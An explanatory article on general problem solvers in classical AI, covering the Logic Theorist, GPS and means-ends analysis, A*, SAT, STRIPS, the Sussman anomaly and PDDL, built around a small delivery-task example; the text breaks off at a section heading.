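# General problem solvers in classical AI, from the General Problem Solver to automated planners

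## One solver, many problem descriptions

In classical artificial intelligence, a general problem solver is a program that receives its problem as input. The solver stays the same from problem to problem, and only the problem description changes. This description, written in a formal language, states the starting situation, the permitted steps or constraints, and the goal. An ordinary route-planning program has trucks and roads written into its code, so it can only plan routes. A general solver has neither in its code, and the same code returns a list of drives, loads and unloads for a delivery problem or a list of slides for a sliding-tile puzzle.

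Researchers have built programs this way since the late 1950s. The main families are automated planners, which find sequences of actions; theorem provers, which find proofs; satisfiability and constraint solvers, which find values that meet a set of conditions; and Soar, an architecture that treats all its work as problem solving. In *Automated Planning*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Basel, Helmert (2025) describes their common requirement: the developer of the algorithm does not know which tasks it will have to solve. A program that meets this requirement is goal-agnostic, meaning it can pursue any goal that can be stated in its input language, with no change to the code.

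A solver can handle only problems written in its input language. A planner accepts planning problems and a satisfiability solver accepts logical formulas, but neither accepts a request in plain English. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, calls solvers general because they must deal with any problem that fits their mathematical model. On Geffner's account, the hand-written programs of the 1960s and 1970s tended to fail on cases that their programmers had not foreseen, and from the 1980s research moved towards algorithms for well-defined mathematical tasks. Some of these algorithms were learners, which derive a function from data. Others were solvers, which need no training because they compute each answer from the problem description.

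Generality of this kind is easy to achieve. A program that tries every possible sequence of steps is perfectly general, but it will not finish on most sizable problems. A useful solver needs guidance about where to look, so any claim for a general solver raises the question of how much of that guidance the solver produced and how much came from people who already understood the task.

### The delivery task

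Most planners search a state space. Helmert defines a state space by six components: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a cost of zero or more for each action, a set of transitions, an initial state, and a set of goal states. A transition is a triple (s, a, s′), meaning that action a leads from state s to state s′. An action can lead to at most one state from any given state. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state, and an optimal plan has the lowest total cost. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) describes planners as systems that choose actions to satisfy the user's goal.

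The example from here on is a small delivery task. Towns A, B and C lie in a line, with roads joining A to B and B to C. A truck and a package are both at A. The goal is to have the package at C and the truck back at A. The task closely resembles a four-town teaching problem in *Planning, Part II* (Koehler and Torralba, 2019). Delivering packages is a domain, a kind of problem with fixed rules, and this task, with its three towns and one package, is an instance of that domain.

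Seven facts can be true or false: the truck is at A, at B or at C, and the package is at A, at B, at C or in the truck. There are ten actions, each with a cost of 1. Four are drives (A to B, B to A, B to C, C to B), three load the package at one of the towns, and three unload it. The shortest plan has six steps: load at A, drive to B, drive to C, unload, drive to B, drive to A. Half of the goal, the truck being at A, is already true at the start, but every plan has to make it false for a while, which causes problems for several methods.

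Seven true-or-false facts allow 2^7 = 128 combinations, but the truck is always in one town and the package in one place, so only 3 × 4 = 12 states can occur. With ten packages, the description grows to 43 facts and 64 actions, still about a page, while the number of states rises to 3 × 4^10, or about three million. With fifty packages it is above 10^30. Nau (2007), in *Current Trends in Automated Planning*, notes that even very simple problems can have many orders of magnitude more states than the universe has particles. If the whole graph of states fitted in memory, planning would be ordinary path-finding. Graphs this large do not fit, so a planner has to work from the compact description and generate states as it needs them.

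The task also assumes that the planner has complete information, every action has one certain result, nothing moves unless the planner moves it, and the goal concerns only the final state. Planning under these simplifying assumptions is called classical planning. Nau lists them and observes that they exclude most problems of practical interest, including Mars exploration.

### A test and a generator

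State spaces fit planning well, but proofs and puzzles need a looser definition. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon offered one in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976). To state a problem, they wrote, is to supply a test that recognises solutions and a generator that produces candidates. To solve it is to generate a candidate that passes the test. They presented this as an answer to an old puzzle in Plato's *Meno*, which asks how anyone can look for what they do not know, or recognise it when they find it. The test makes recognition possible. In the delivery task, the generator produces sequences of actions, and the test runs each sequence and checks where the package and the truck end up.

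Their example is solving the equation AX + B = CX + D for X. A crude generator produces numbers for X one at a time, and the test substitutes each into the equation. A better generator rewrites the equation. It subtracts CX from both sides, then subtracts B, then divides by A − C. Each step removes one visible difference between the current expression and the form "X = some number", and the generator never takes a wrong step. Part of the test is now built into the generator, along with some school algebra that a person had to supply.

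### Search programs and declared facts

The two-part design has two origins. One is the Logic Theorist, a program for finding proofs in elementary symbolic logic. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) describe loading first the program, then a list of axioms and earlier theorems it could use, and finally an expression to prove. The program then searched what they called "a very large space of possible solutions". It mostly worked backwards from the expression and tried substitutions only in theorems similar to it, about a tenth of the list.

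Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems of chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, in the book's order. It proved 38, about half of them in less than a minute each. They estimated that the main exhaustive method they had devised would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

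In the first experiment, the Logic Theorist stored each theorem as it proved it, and it then proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. In two follow-up runs with the same code, it failed to prove 2.12 from the axioms alone, but succeeded in fifteen minutes when the experimenters restored one earlier theorem. Whitehead and Russell therefore deserve credit for some of the 38 successes, because they had arranged the theorems so that each helped prove the next. The program was also general only within logic, because its code contained the rules of inference. Newell and Simon later described its successor, the General Problem Solver, as perhaps the first program to separate problem-solving mechanisms from the task.

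The other origin is the advice taker, a program that John McCarthy proposed at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), McCarthy complained that the Logic Theorist's heuristics, its rules for where to search first, were all in the program. He wanted them in the input language with everything else, so that people could improve the advice taker's behaviour "merely by making statements to it".

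McCarthy's worked example is a trip to the airport. The premises include at(I, desk), at(desk, home) and at(car, home), a rule that a person can walk between places in a walkable area, a similar rule for driving, and general rules for chaining actions. Another premise, want(at(I, airport)), states the goal, and the user can give the program a different destination by changing only that line. From these premises, the program should deduce that walking to the car and then driving will achieve the goal, and so conclude do(go(desk, car, walking)).

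McCarthy left open how the program would pick the relevant premises from everything in its memory, and how it would guide the deduction once it had them. Moving the heuristics into the language does not answer either question. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, replying at the symposium, attacked the premises. McCarthy had declared "at" transitive, so that whatever is at the desk is also at home. But if being at a desk means being right next to it, Bar-Hillel argued, the rule would put everything next to everything else. Even valid reasoning from such a premise will lead a solver to false conclusions. Fifteen years after the proposal, Stanford's AI laboratory (1973), where McCarthy then worked, credited the paper as the first to separate representation from heuristics, and reported that nobody had managed to build the advice taker.

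### Search trees, greedy search and A*

A search begins by expanding the initial state, which means producing every state that a single action can reach. The solver then expands one of the results, and so on, and the growing record is a search tree. If every expansion yields B branches, the tree has B^D branches at depth D. The ten-package delivery task has a shortest plan of 24 steps and offers about 11 actions at each step, so its tree has 11^24, or roughly 10^25, branches at that depth. This is no obstacle, because most of those branches lead back to the same three million states by different routes, and a solver can avoid a great deal of work by detecting repeats. The solver still needs some way to choose among the states that remain.

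In planning, a heuristic is usually a function h that estimates the remaining cost from a state to the goal. Koehler and Torralba give two search algorithms in a single piece of pseudocode because the algorithms differ only in how they order the states awaiting expansion. Greedy best-first search takes the state with the lowest h. It often finds a plan quickly, but it ignores the cost of reaching each state, so the plan may have a higher cost than necessary. A* takes the state with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the cost of the lowest-cost path found so far from the start to that state.

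Hart, Nilsson and Raphael introduced A* in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968). They illustrate it with a road map, using the straight-line distance to the destination as h. In a smaller example, a start node has arcs to n1 at cost 3 and to n2 at cost 7. Expanding n1 reveals an arc from n1 to n2 at cost 3, so the algorithm lowers g(n2) from 7 to 6 and records the new route.

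Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* finds a lowest-cost path if h, the estimated remaining cost, never exceeds the true remaining cost. Suppose A* stopped at a goal it had reached by a higher-cost path. Some node on a lowest-cost path would still be on the list of nodes to expand, and A* would already have found the lowest-cost way to reach it. Because h never overestimates, that node's f, the cost of reaching it plus h, would be at most the cost of the lowest-cost path. This is less than the goal's f, so A* would have chosen the node first. Under a further assumption about the consistency of the estimates, they also showed that no algorithm with the same information and the same guarantee expands fewer nodes.

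How much this helps depends on h. If h = 0 everywhere, a valid but uninformative estimate, A* expands all 11 non-goal states of the delivery task before it reaches the goal. With a perfect estimate, it expands only the 6 along the plan. A simple alternative is to count the goal facts that are still false. This count is 1 in the start state, where the true distance to the goal is 6, and it rises as soon as the truck leaves A. With this estimate, A* expands 10 or 11 states, depending on how it breaks ties, saving at most one expansion compared with h = 0.

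Newell and Simon classified best-first search as a weak method, a technique for problems where the solver lacks the knowledge to avoid search. Weak methods apply to many problems but usually require a lot of search.

### Clauses and hardness

Satisfiability solvers take a different kind of description, a set of clauses. A clause is a list of statements, some possibly negated, at least one of which must be true. For example, "the truck is at A, or at B, or at C" is a clause, and so is "the truck is not at A, or it is not at B". The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to determine whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause in the set true.

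A planning problem can be written as a set of clauses once the number of steps is fixed. For the delivery task with six steps and one action per step, a direct translation has one variable for each of the seven facts at each of seven moments and one for each of the ten actions at each step, which makes 49 + 60 = 109 variables. One clause is "the truck does not drive from A to B at step 2, or it is at B after step 2". Any assignment that satisfies all the clauses gives a plan. With five steps, no assignment satisfies them all, which proves that no five-step plan exists.

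The theory of computation sorts such problems by difficulty. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory bounded in the same way, however long it takes. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly on every input, even with unlimited time and memory.

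A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem there translates quickly into it. SAT was the first problem shown to be complete for NP, a result that the survey *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* credits to Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin, who worked independently in the 1970s. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, as Geffner notes, but becomes NP-complete when the number of steps is fixed. The difference arises because even the shortest plan for a briefly described problem can be too long to write down or check. Richer description languages make planning harder still, and Nau, in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*, gives the worst case as undecidable.

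### Where the guidance comes from

Since no solver can afford to look everywhere, it needs guidance, and there are three places to get it.

One place to put guidance is the solver's own code. Examples are A*'s rule of taking the lowest f first and the Logic Theorist's method of working backwards. In a general solver, such rules have to make sense for every problem the input language can state. Adding rules about trucks to the code makes the program specific to trucking problems. Nau calls such planners domain-specific and says that most planners in practical use by 2007 were of this kind. Examples include software for the Mars rovers, a program for bending sheet metal, and Bridge Baron, which won the 1997 computer bridge championship.

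A solver can also compute guidance from the problem description. A crude example is counting the goal facts that are not yet met. The solver can do this for any goal in any domain, without any knowledge specific to packages. A heuristic computed this way is domain-independent.

The third source is knowledge that someone supplies about one domain along with the description, such as the rule "Never unload a package except at its destination." In the delivery task, this rule cuts the reachable states from 12 to 9, and with many packages the saving is very large. Nau uses the term "domain-configurable" for planners that have a general engine but accept rules like this to restrict the search. If a planner with the rule beats one without it, the result reflects the rule as much as the engine.

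The boundaries are less clear than they appear in the list, because describing a problem always involves human judgement. Whoever wrote the seven facts of the delivery task had already decided that fuel, traffic and the driver's working hours do not matter, and a solver can find the six-step plan instantly partly because of that decision.

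## The General Problem Solver and means-ends analysis

The General Problem Solver, or GPS, was an attempt to keep the Logic Theorist's kind of search without building logic into the code. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on it in 1957. Their conference paper *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, printed in *Computers and Automation* (1959), explains that they had asked college students to think aloud while solving problems in symbolic logic. According to Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *The Research of Allen Newell*, the recordings showed a more goal-directed strategy than the Logic Theorist's. The students tended to pick a rule because it would bring the current expression closer to the one they wanted. Newell, Shaw and Simon built GPS to reproduce this behaviour and to work on subjects other than logic.

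GPS accepts problems stated in terms of objects and operators. An operator is anything that turns one object into another. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In logic, the objects are expressions and the operators are rules of inference.

### Three types of goal

GPS uses a method called means-ends analysis. Newell, Shaw and Simon introduce it with the example of a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The present situation differs from the desired one in distance, which a car can change. The car won't start, so it needs a battery, which a repair shop can supply. The people at the shop don't know that the parent needs one, so the parent has to telephone. At each point the parent finds a difference, thinks of something that removes differences of that kind, and deals with whatever prevents its use.

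GPS does this with three types of goal, each with its own method:

- **Transform object a into object b.** GPS compares the two. If they match, the goal is achieved. If not, GPS creates a goal to reduce the difference it has found. Success produces a new object c, and GPS creates another goal, to transform c into b.
- **Reduce a difference between a and b.** GPS looks up an operator that affects this kind of difference and creates a goal to apply it to a.
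- **Apply an operator to a.** GPS compares a with the operator's input form, which is a pattern describing what the operator can work on. If a fits, GPS produces the result. If it doesn't, GPS creates a goal to change a until it fits.

The methods therefore call each other to any depth. Before attempting a new goal, GPS also checks whether the goal is worth pursuing and rejects it if not.

### The table of connections

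To reduce a difference, GPS consults a table of connections, which lists the operators relevant to each difference. It also has a ranking of the differences by difficulty. The logic task has twelve rules and six kinds of difference. The table below gives the differences from hardest to easiest, with one relevant rule for each.

| Difference | Example | A rule that affects it |
|---|---|---|
| A variable is missing or extra | "P or P" and "P or Q" | From A, infer "A or X" |
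| A variable occurs too often or too seldom | "P or P" and "P" | "A or A" becomes "A" |
| Sign | "Q" and "not-Q" | "A implies B" becomes "not-B implies not-A" |
| Connective | "P implies Q" and "P or Q" | "A implies B" becomes "not-A or B" |
| Grouping | "P or (Q or R)" and "(P or Q) or R" | "A or (B or C)" becomes "(A or B) or C" |
| Position | "P or Q" and "Q or P" | "A or B" becomes "B or A" |

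GPS treats any difference in part of an expression as easier than any difference in the whole. It works on hard differences first, even if removing them creates new, easier ones. GPS also uses the ranking to test its progress. If removing one difference requires removing another that is no easier, GPS can abandon that approach.

### A ten-goal proof

*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) follows the program through a short problem, turning "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The run takes ten goals.

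| Goal | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transform "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R" | The two sides of "and" are in the wrong positions |
| 2 | Reduce the difference in position | The table suggests swapping the sides |
| 3 | Apply "A and B" → "B and A" | "(not-P implies Q) and R" |
| 4 | Transform this into "(Q or P) and R" | The left part has "implies" where it needs "or" |
| 5 | Reduce the difference in connective | The table suggests the rule for "implies" |
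| 6 | Apply "A implies B" → "not-A or B" to the left part | "(P or Q) and R" |
| 7 | Transform this into "(Q or P) and R" | P and Q are in the wrong positions |
| 8 | Reduce the difference in position in the left part | The table suggests swapping them |
| 9 | Apply "A or B" → "B or A" to the left part | "(Q or P) and R" |
| 10 | Transform this into "(Q or P) and R" | No difference remains |

At goal 3, GPS matches the expression against the pattern "A and B", so A stands for R and B for "not-P implies Q". At goal 6, A stands for not-P, so not-A is a double negative, which reduces to P. Goal 5 is the first that GPS can test for progress. GPS compares the difference in connective, which affects only the left part, with the earlier difference in position, which affected the whole expression. The new difference is easier, so GPS continues. When goal 10 succeeds, goals 7, 4 and 1 succeed with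 it.

Every operator in this run worked on the first attempt. In another trace of the same problem, on the teaching page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, GPS first tries a different rule on "not-P implies Q". The expression doesn't fit that rule's input form, so GPS creates a goal to reduce the mismatch. It then rejects this goal because it is no easier than one it is already working on, and turns to the rule for "implies".

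The delivery task shows how much GPS depends on the ranking of differences. Suppose someone gives GPS four differences, from hardest to easiest: the package is not at C, the package is not in the truck, the truck is two roads from where it is needed, and the truck is one road away. GPS first finds that the package is not at C and selects unloading it there from the table. This requires the package to be in the truck and the truck to be at C, so GPS loads the package and drives to B and then to C. After unloading, the only difference left is that the truck is two roads from A, and two more drives remove it, completing the six-step plan.

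Now suppose the person ranks the truck's position as harder than the package's. The truck starts where it should finish, but GPS must move it to C to unload the package. The progress test rejects this subgoal because it involves a harder difference than the one GPS is working to remove. GPS therefore finds no plan, even though the operators, start and goal are unchanged.

### How much of GPS was general

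Newell, Shaw and Simon called the program general because it separated the problem-solving heuristics from the subject matter and could use the same heuristics on different subjects. By 1963 this separation was visible in the computer's memory. Newell gives approximate sizes for the parts of GPS-2-2, a version that ran on machines with about 32,000 words of fast storage. The core, which contained nothing about any particular task, took up 4,700 words. The logic task needed another 2,100, and the missionaries and cannibals puzzle needed 900. In this puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank.

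The logic part was almost half the size of the core. Besides the statement of the problem, it held domain-dependent knowledge that people had written: the list of differences, the code to detect them, the table of connections, the ranking, and filters that discarded unpromising operators before GPS tried them. The river-crossing puzzle also needed its own code for moving people, because GPS could not conveniently express those moves as patterns, as it did the rules of logic.

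Newell acknowledged that adding a subject required "an intimate knowledge of the way GPS works". His example was proving trigonometric identities, which he chose because it resembles logic. Someone would have to write new routines to read and print the expressions, a new list of operators, a new table and a new ranking. Simplifying expressions, such as by replacing x + x with 2x, would need its own program, which had taken about 200 instructions in an earlier version of GPS. Sums were also difficult because the patterns had a fixed number of parts, so a rule for A × (B + C) would not fit a sum of four terms. Newell expected chess and various puzzles to be much harder to add.

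Newell, Shaw and Simon observed that a program could work out the table of connections by comparing the two sides of each rule. In "A or B becomes B or A", the letters change places, so the rule must be relevant to differences in position. The table would then come from the problem description, without human advice about which rule to use. A person would still have to choose and rank the differences.

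### Eleven tasks

George Ernst and Newell then tested how far the program's generality could go. Ernst and Newell (1967), in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, treated it as a problem of representation, and they published the full study in 1969 as the book *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*. They gave a revised GPS eleven tasks:

- missionaries and cannibals
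- a similar river crossing by a father and two sons
- the Tower of Hanoi
- measuring water with two jugs
- a puzzle about turning over three coins
- a monkey that must move a box to reach some bananas
- symbolic integration
- a proof in first-order logic
- parsing a sentence
- completing a series of letters
- the bridges of Königsberg

Some of these tasks did not fit the older way of writing objects and goals. The goal in the logic problems had been one exact expression, but in integration any expression without an integral sign will do, so the goal has to be a condition that many different objects could meet. Sums and products also had to match in any order and with any number of terms, the difficulty Newell had met with trigonometry. In each case, a person had to find a representation that could express the task and still let the methods of GPS work, including finding differences between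 objects.

The Königsberg bridge problem shows a different limit. The task is to cross each of the city's seven bridges exactly once in a single walk. Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century that this is impossible, by counting the bridges that meet at each piece of land. GPS could only search for a walk and fail to find one, because none of its three methods could lead it to count bridges.

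The other ten were small problems, and success on them is evidence only of breadth. Laird and Rosenbloom list as one weakness of GPS that a programmer had to formulate each problem. Deciding which operators and which aspects of a situation matter is often the key to solving a problem, and the programmer made those decisions for GPS. Laird and Rosenbloom also report that its subroutines had no information about the wider context and tended to dig "into a deeper and deeper hole".

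### Good differences and triangular tables

Some sets of differences make a problem almost trivial, while others give GPS little help. The Fool's Disks puzzle has four concentric disks, each with eight numbers around its edge. The numbers line up in eight columns, like spokes, and the player turns the disks until every column adds up to 12. Each disk has eight positions, so there are 8^4 = 4,096 arrangements. An obvious difference to give GPS is "some column does not add up to 12". Every turn of every disk affects this difference, so the table of connections does not help GPS choose a move.

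A better set uses three differences. The columns can be labelled north, north-east, east and so on. If every column adds up to 12, then the north, east, south and west columns together add up to 48, and each pair of opposite columns adds up to 24. A quarter turn of a disk keeps its north, east, south and west numbers within those four columns, so their total stays the same. A half turn swaps the numbers in opposite columns, so it also leaves the sum of each pair unchanged.

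| Difference, hardest first | One-eighth turn | Quarter turn | Half turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, east, south and west do not total 48 | can reduce it | no effect | no effect |
| Some opposite pair does not total 24 | may disturb it | can reduce it | no effect |
| Some column does not total 12 | may disturb it | may disturb it | can reduce it |

This table is triangular, meaning that every entry above the diagonal is "no effect", so an operator for removing an easy difference never brings back a harder one. GPS can therefore fix the total of 48 with one-eighth turns, then the pairs with quarter turns, then the single columns with half turns. At each stage it either turns a disk or leaves it alone, which gives 2^4 = 16 combinations for the four disks. If the choice at each stage can be completed at the next, the search covers at most 48 combinations instead of 4,096. Sometimes it can't,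 and the solver has to go back and choose again.

Other methods also depend on choices like these. *A Comparison of Three Problem-Solving Methods* (1977), by Ranan Banerji and Ernst, compares GPS with two methods that solve a simplified problem before the real one. One is ABSTRIPS, a 1970s planner that deals with the most important conditions first. The other is the "planning" method that Newell and Simon developed as an extension of GPS. In logic, this method ignores connectives, signs and the order of symbols, finds a proof in the simplified notation, and uses it as a guide to the full proof. In the ten-goal example, this simplification makes the starting and final expressions the same, leaving only the details to fill in.

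With matching heuristic parameters, the three methods would probably solve much the same problems. For GPS, the parameters are the differences, their ranking and the table of connections. For the other two, they determine which details the simplified problem leaves out. In Fool's Disks, for example, removing the hardest difference first amounts to solving a simplified puzzle in which only the total of 48 matters, and the later stages restore the detail. The choice of parameters may well affect efficiency more than the choice of method. In Fool's Disks, the better of the two sets of differences makes the search far smaller with the same method. People supplied the parameters in all three systems, so a fast solution may reflect their understanding of the puzzle more than the solver's ability.

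### The name

By then the name embarrassed some researchers. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) attacked the habit of naming programs after what their authors hoped they would do, and used GPS as one of his examples. He wrote that the name had "caused everybody a lot of needless excitement and distraction" and proposed "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

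McDermott's name describes the search better. GPS identifies a particular difference between two objects, picks an operator from a list, and moves to another object. A reader who knew only the original name would expect far more and would not guess that someone had to write the list.

But Newell and his colleagues had been fairly careful about what they meant by "general". Newell wrote that the name expressed an aspiration to handle a wide range of tasks, and also the fact that the program's organisation was independent of the task "in many respects". The second claim was true, since the same core worked on both logic and the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. McDermott's replacement name, "local-feature-guided network searcher", omits this property because it could also describe a program written only for logic.

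## Describing actions and goals in STRIPS and PDDL

A person had to tell GPS which operators affected which differences. STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, could work this out from the descriptions of its actions. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote it to plan for Shakey, a mobile robot that pushed boxes from room to room. Planners still describe actions much as STRIPS did (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971).

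### Preconditions, additions and deletions

A STRIPS operator has a precondition that must be true before the action, an add list of facts that the action makes true, and a delete list of facts that it makes false. In the delivery task, driving from A to B has the precondition "truck at A", adds "truck at B" and deletes "truck at A".

In the simplified form common today, a state s is the set of facts that are true, and the three parts of an action a are also sets of facts. The planner may apply a in s if every fact in pre(a) is in s. The next state is

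s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

which means: remove the deleted facts from s, then put in the added ones. A state satisfies the goal if it contains every goal fact. The delivery task starts in {truck at A, package at A}. Loading the package gives {truck at A, package in truck}, and driving to B gives {truck at B, package in truck}. The drive operator does not mention the package, so the package stays in the truck.

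STRIPS assumes that an operator affects only what its two lists mention. Fikes and Nilsson called this the "STRIPS assumption" in *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993). It is a substantial assumption about the world, but it keeps the descriptions short. Before STRIPS, their colleague Cordell Green had built a planner that worked entirely by proving theorems, but the difficulty of stating in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged had held it back.

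### Searching with failed proofs

In the 1971 program, each state was a set of formulas in first-order logic. These could include general rules, such as "an object in one place is not in a different place", as well as facts. STRIPS used a theorem prover to check whether a goal or precondition followed from a state, and a search modelled on GPS to choose actions.

If the prover could not prove the goal, STRIPS treated the unfinished proof as the difference to reduce. Fikes and Nilsson illustrate this with a robot at place a and three boxes at b, c and d. The goal is to have all the boxes in one place.

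1. The prover finds box 1 at b, but it cannot show that boxes 2 and 3 are there too.
2. STRIPS looks for an operator whose add list would let the proof continue, and finds "push box 2 to b". This requires the robot to be where box 2 is, at c.
3. The prover cannot show that the robot is at c. The operator "go to c" would supply this fact, and the robot can do it immediately.
4. STRIPS applies both operators to its model of the world and returns to the original goal. Only box 3 is now out of place, and STRIPS deals with it in the same way.

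The plan has four steps: go to c, push box 2 to b, go to d, and push box 3 to b. Green's planner had failed on this problem and had solved only a simpler two-step version.

GPS chose operators using a table of connections that people wrote by hand. STRIPS instead computes this guidance by matching unfinished proofs against operators' add lists. Because the match ignores delete lists, STRIPS may choose an operator that adds one missing fact but deletes another that the proof needs.

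Fikes and Nilsson also gave STRIPS three tasks in a model of five connected spaces, with seven operators. STRIPS took 66 seconds to plan how to push three boxes together, 123 seconds to plan a route to another room, and 113 seconds to plan how to turn on a light switch that the robot could reach only from a box. Theorem proving took most of the time. Little of the search was wasted. STRIPS generated 21 nodes for the light switch task, 13 of them on the solution path, and almost no nodes off the path for the other two tasks.

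The light-switch plan includes an unnecessary climb. The robot goes to a box, climbs onto it, climbs off, pushes it to the switch, climbs on again and turns on the light. The first climb satisfies one precondition of turning on the light, being on a box, but the robot has to get down again to satisfy the other, having the box next to the switch. Fikes and Nilsson attributed the detour to the search's tendency to follow one line of steps as far as it could. They noted in a footnote that the real robot could not climb boxes or turn on switches.

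When the real Shakey carried out an action, the resulting state often differed from the one in the plan. Fikes and Nilsson therefore added a monitor that computed, for each point in the plan, the facts that the remaining steps depended on. After every action, the monitor checked whether the goal was true, then whether the facts needed for the last step were, then those for the last two steps, and so on. It resumed the plan at the latest point whose facts held, or requested a new plan if there was none. If the package in the delivery task slipped off during loading, only the facts needed for the whole plan would still hold, so the monitor would repeat the loading.

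### The Sussman anomaly

The wasted climb shows a general problem with working on one goal at a time. The standard example has three blocks. Block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A hand can move one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it.

Suppose a planner starts with "A on B". It moves C to the table and A onto B. To put B on C, it then has to take A off again, which undoes the first part of the goal. Starting with "B on C" is worse, because moving B onto C buries A under two blocks. In both cases the planner has to repeat work:

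| Order of work | Moves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "A on B" first | C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
| "B on C" first | B onto C, B to table, C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 7 |
| Both together | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

The best plan clears A as the first step toward "A on B", then achieves "B on C", and finally puts A on B. Planning for one part and then appending a plan for the other cannot produce this order of steps.

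The goals in the delivery task are easier to achieve one at a time than those in the blocks problem, which conflict in either order. A planner that delivers the package first and then sends the truck home gets the six-step plan without repeating any work.

The problem is named after Gerald Sussman, whose program HACKER wrote its own procedures for moving blocks and improved with practice (*A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, 1973). For a goal with several parts, HACKER's procedures achieved each part in turn and then "protected" it. According to Sussman's *Progress Report* (1973), protection was meant to catch bugs caused by one subgoal interfering with another. It can detect the conflict in the three-block problem, but a planner that never broke protection would find no plan, whichever subgoal it tried first.

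Some teaching materials, including UMBC's lecture slides, present the anomaly as a problem that classic STRIPS could not handle. But according to Tate (1975), STRIPS and HACKER could solve many problems of this kind because they could retry a goal after undoing it, though STRIPS often produced longer plans than necessary. Nau (1993) likewise attributes most of the interest in the anomaly to the quality of the best plan that earlier procedures could find.

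### Leaving the order open

Earl Sacerdoti's *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (1975) represented a plan as a partial ordering instead of a sequence. In a partial ordering, some steps must come before others and the rest have no fixed order. A partial-order planner adds an ordering only when there is a reason to.

In the three-block problem, the planner needs the steps "B onto C" and "A onto B" for the goal, and "C to table" to clear A. The preconditions and deletions then determine the order:

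- "A onto B" requires A to be clear, so it must follow "C to table".
- "A onto B" covers B, but "B onto C" requires B to be clear, so "B onto C" must come before "A onto B".
- "B onto C" covers C, but "C to table" requires C to be clear, so "C to table" must come before "B onto C".

The three-move plan is the only sequence that satisfies all three constraints. In other problems, the constraints leave much of the order open. For example, a truck can load ten packages at A in 3,628,800 different orders, and a single partial-order plan covers them all.

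A planner sometimes still has to guess which of two steps to put first, because either order would resolve a conflict. Tate (1977), who built the planner NONLIN on Sacerdoti's idea, noted that Sacerdoti's own program, NOAH, made such choices in one particular way and kept no record of the alternatives. NOAH therefore could not revisit a choice that turned out badly.

### A domain file and a problem file

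By the 1990s, planners used many different input languages, which made them hard to compare. A committee chaired by Drew McDermott designed the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) for a planning competition in 1998. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) wrote in its manual, *PDDL*, that they hoped the language would let researchers share problems and compare planners meaningfully.

A PDDL description has two parts. The domain file contains the types of object, the predicates and the actions, which all delivery problems share:

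```
(define (domain delivery)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types truck package town)
  (:predicates
    (truck-at ?t - truck ?x - town)
    (package-at ?p - package ?x - town)
    (in ?p - package ?t - truck)
    (road ?x ?y - town))
  (:action drive
    :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - town)
    :precondition (and (truck-at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
    :effect (and (truck-at ?t ?to) (not (truck-at ?t ?from))))
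  (:action load
    :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?x - town)
    :precondition (and (package-at ?p ?x) (truck-at ?t ?x))
    :effect (and (in ?p ?t) (not (package-at ?p ?x))))
  (:action unload
    :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?x - town)
    :precondition (and (in ?p ?t) (truck-at ?t ?x))
    :effect (and (package-at ?p ?x) (not (in ?p ?t)))))
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables. PDDL has no separate delete list, so an effect that begins with "not" does the same job. The problem file describes one instance:

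```
(define (problem one-package)
  (:domain delivery)
  (:objects truck1 - truck package1 - package a b c - town)
  (:init (truck-at truck1 a) (package-at package1 a)
         (road a b) (road b a) (road b c) (road c b))
  (:goal (and (package-at package1 c) (truck-at truck1 a))))
```

Anything that the initial state does not list is false, so there is no need to write that the truck is not at B. To have the package at B and the truck at C instead, the user changes only one line:

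```
  (:goal (and (package-at package1 b) (truck-at truck1 c))))
```

The same planner will now return load, drive to B, unload, drive to C.

The names in these files are only labels to a planner, so replacing "truck-at" with "q17" throughout would not change the plans it finds. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, made this kind of replacement in 360 PDDL tasks and gave both versions to language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks with the original names and 231 with random strings, while GPT-5's total fell from 205 to 152. The best conventional planner solved 234 with either set of names. The language models were relying partly on the meanings of the words, which a conventional planner cannot use.

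### The competitions and the extensions

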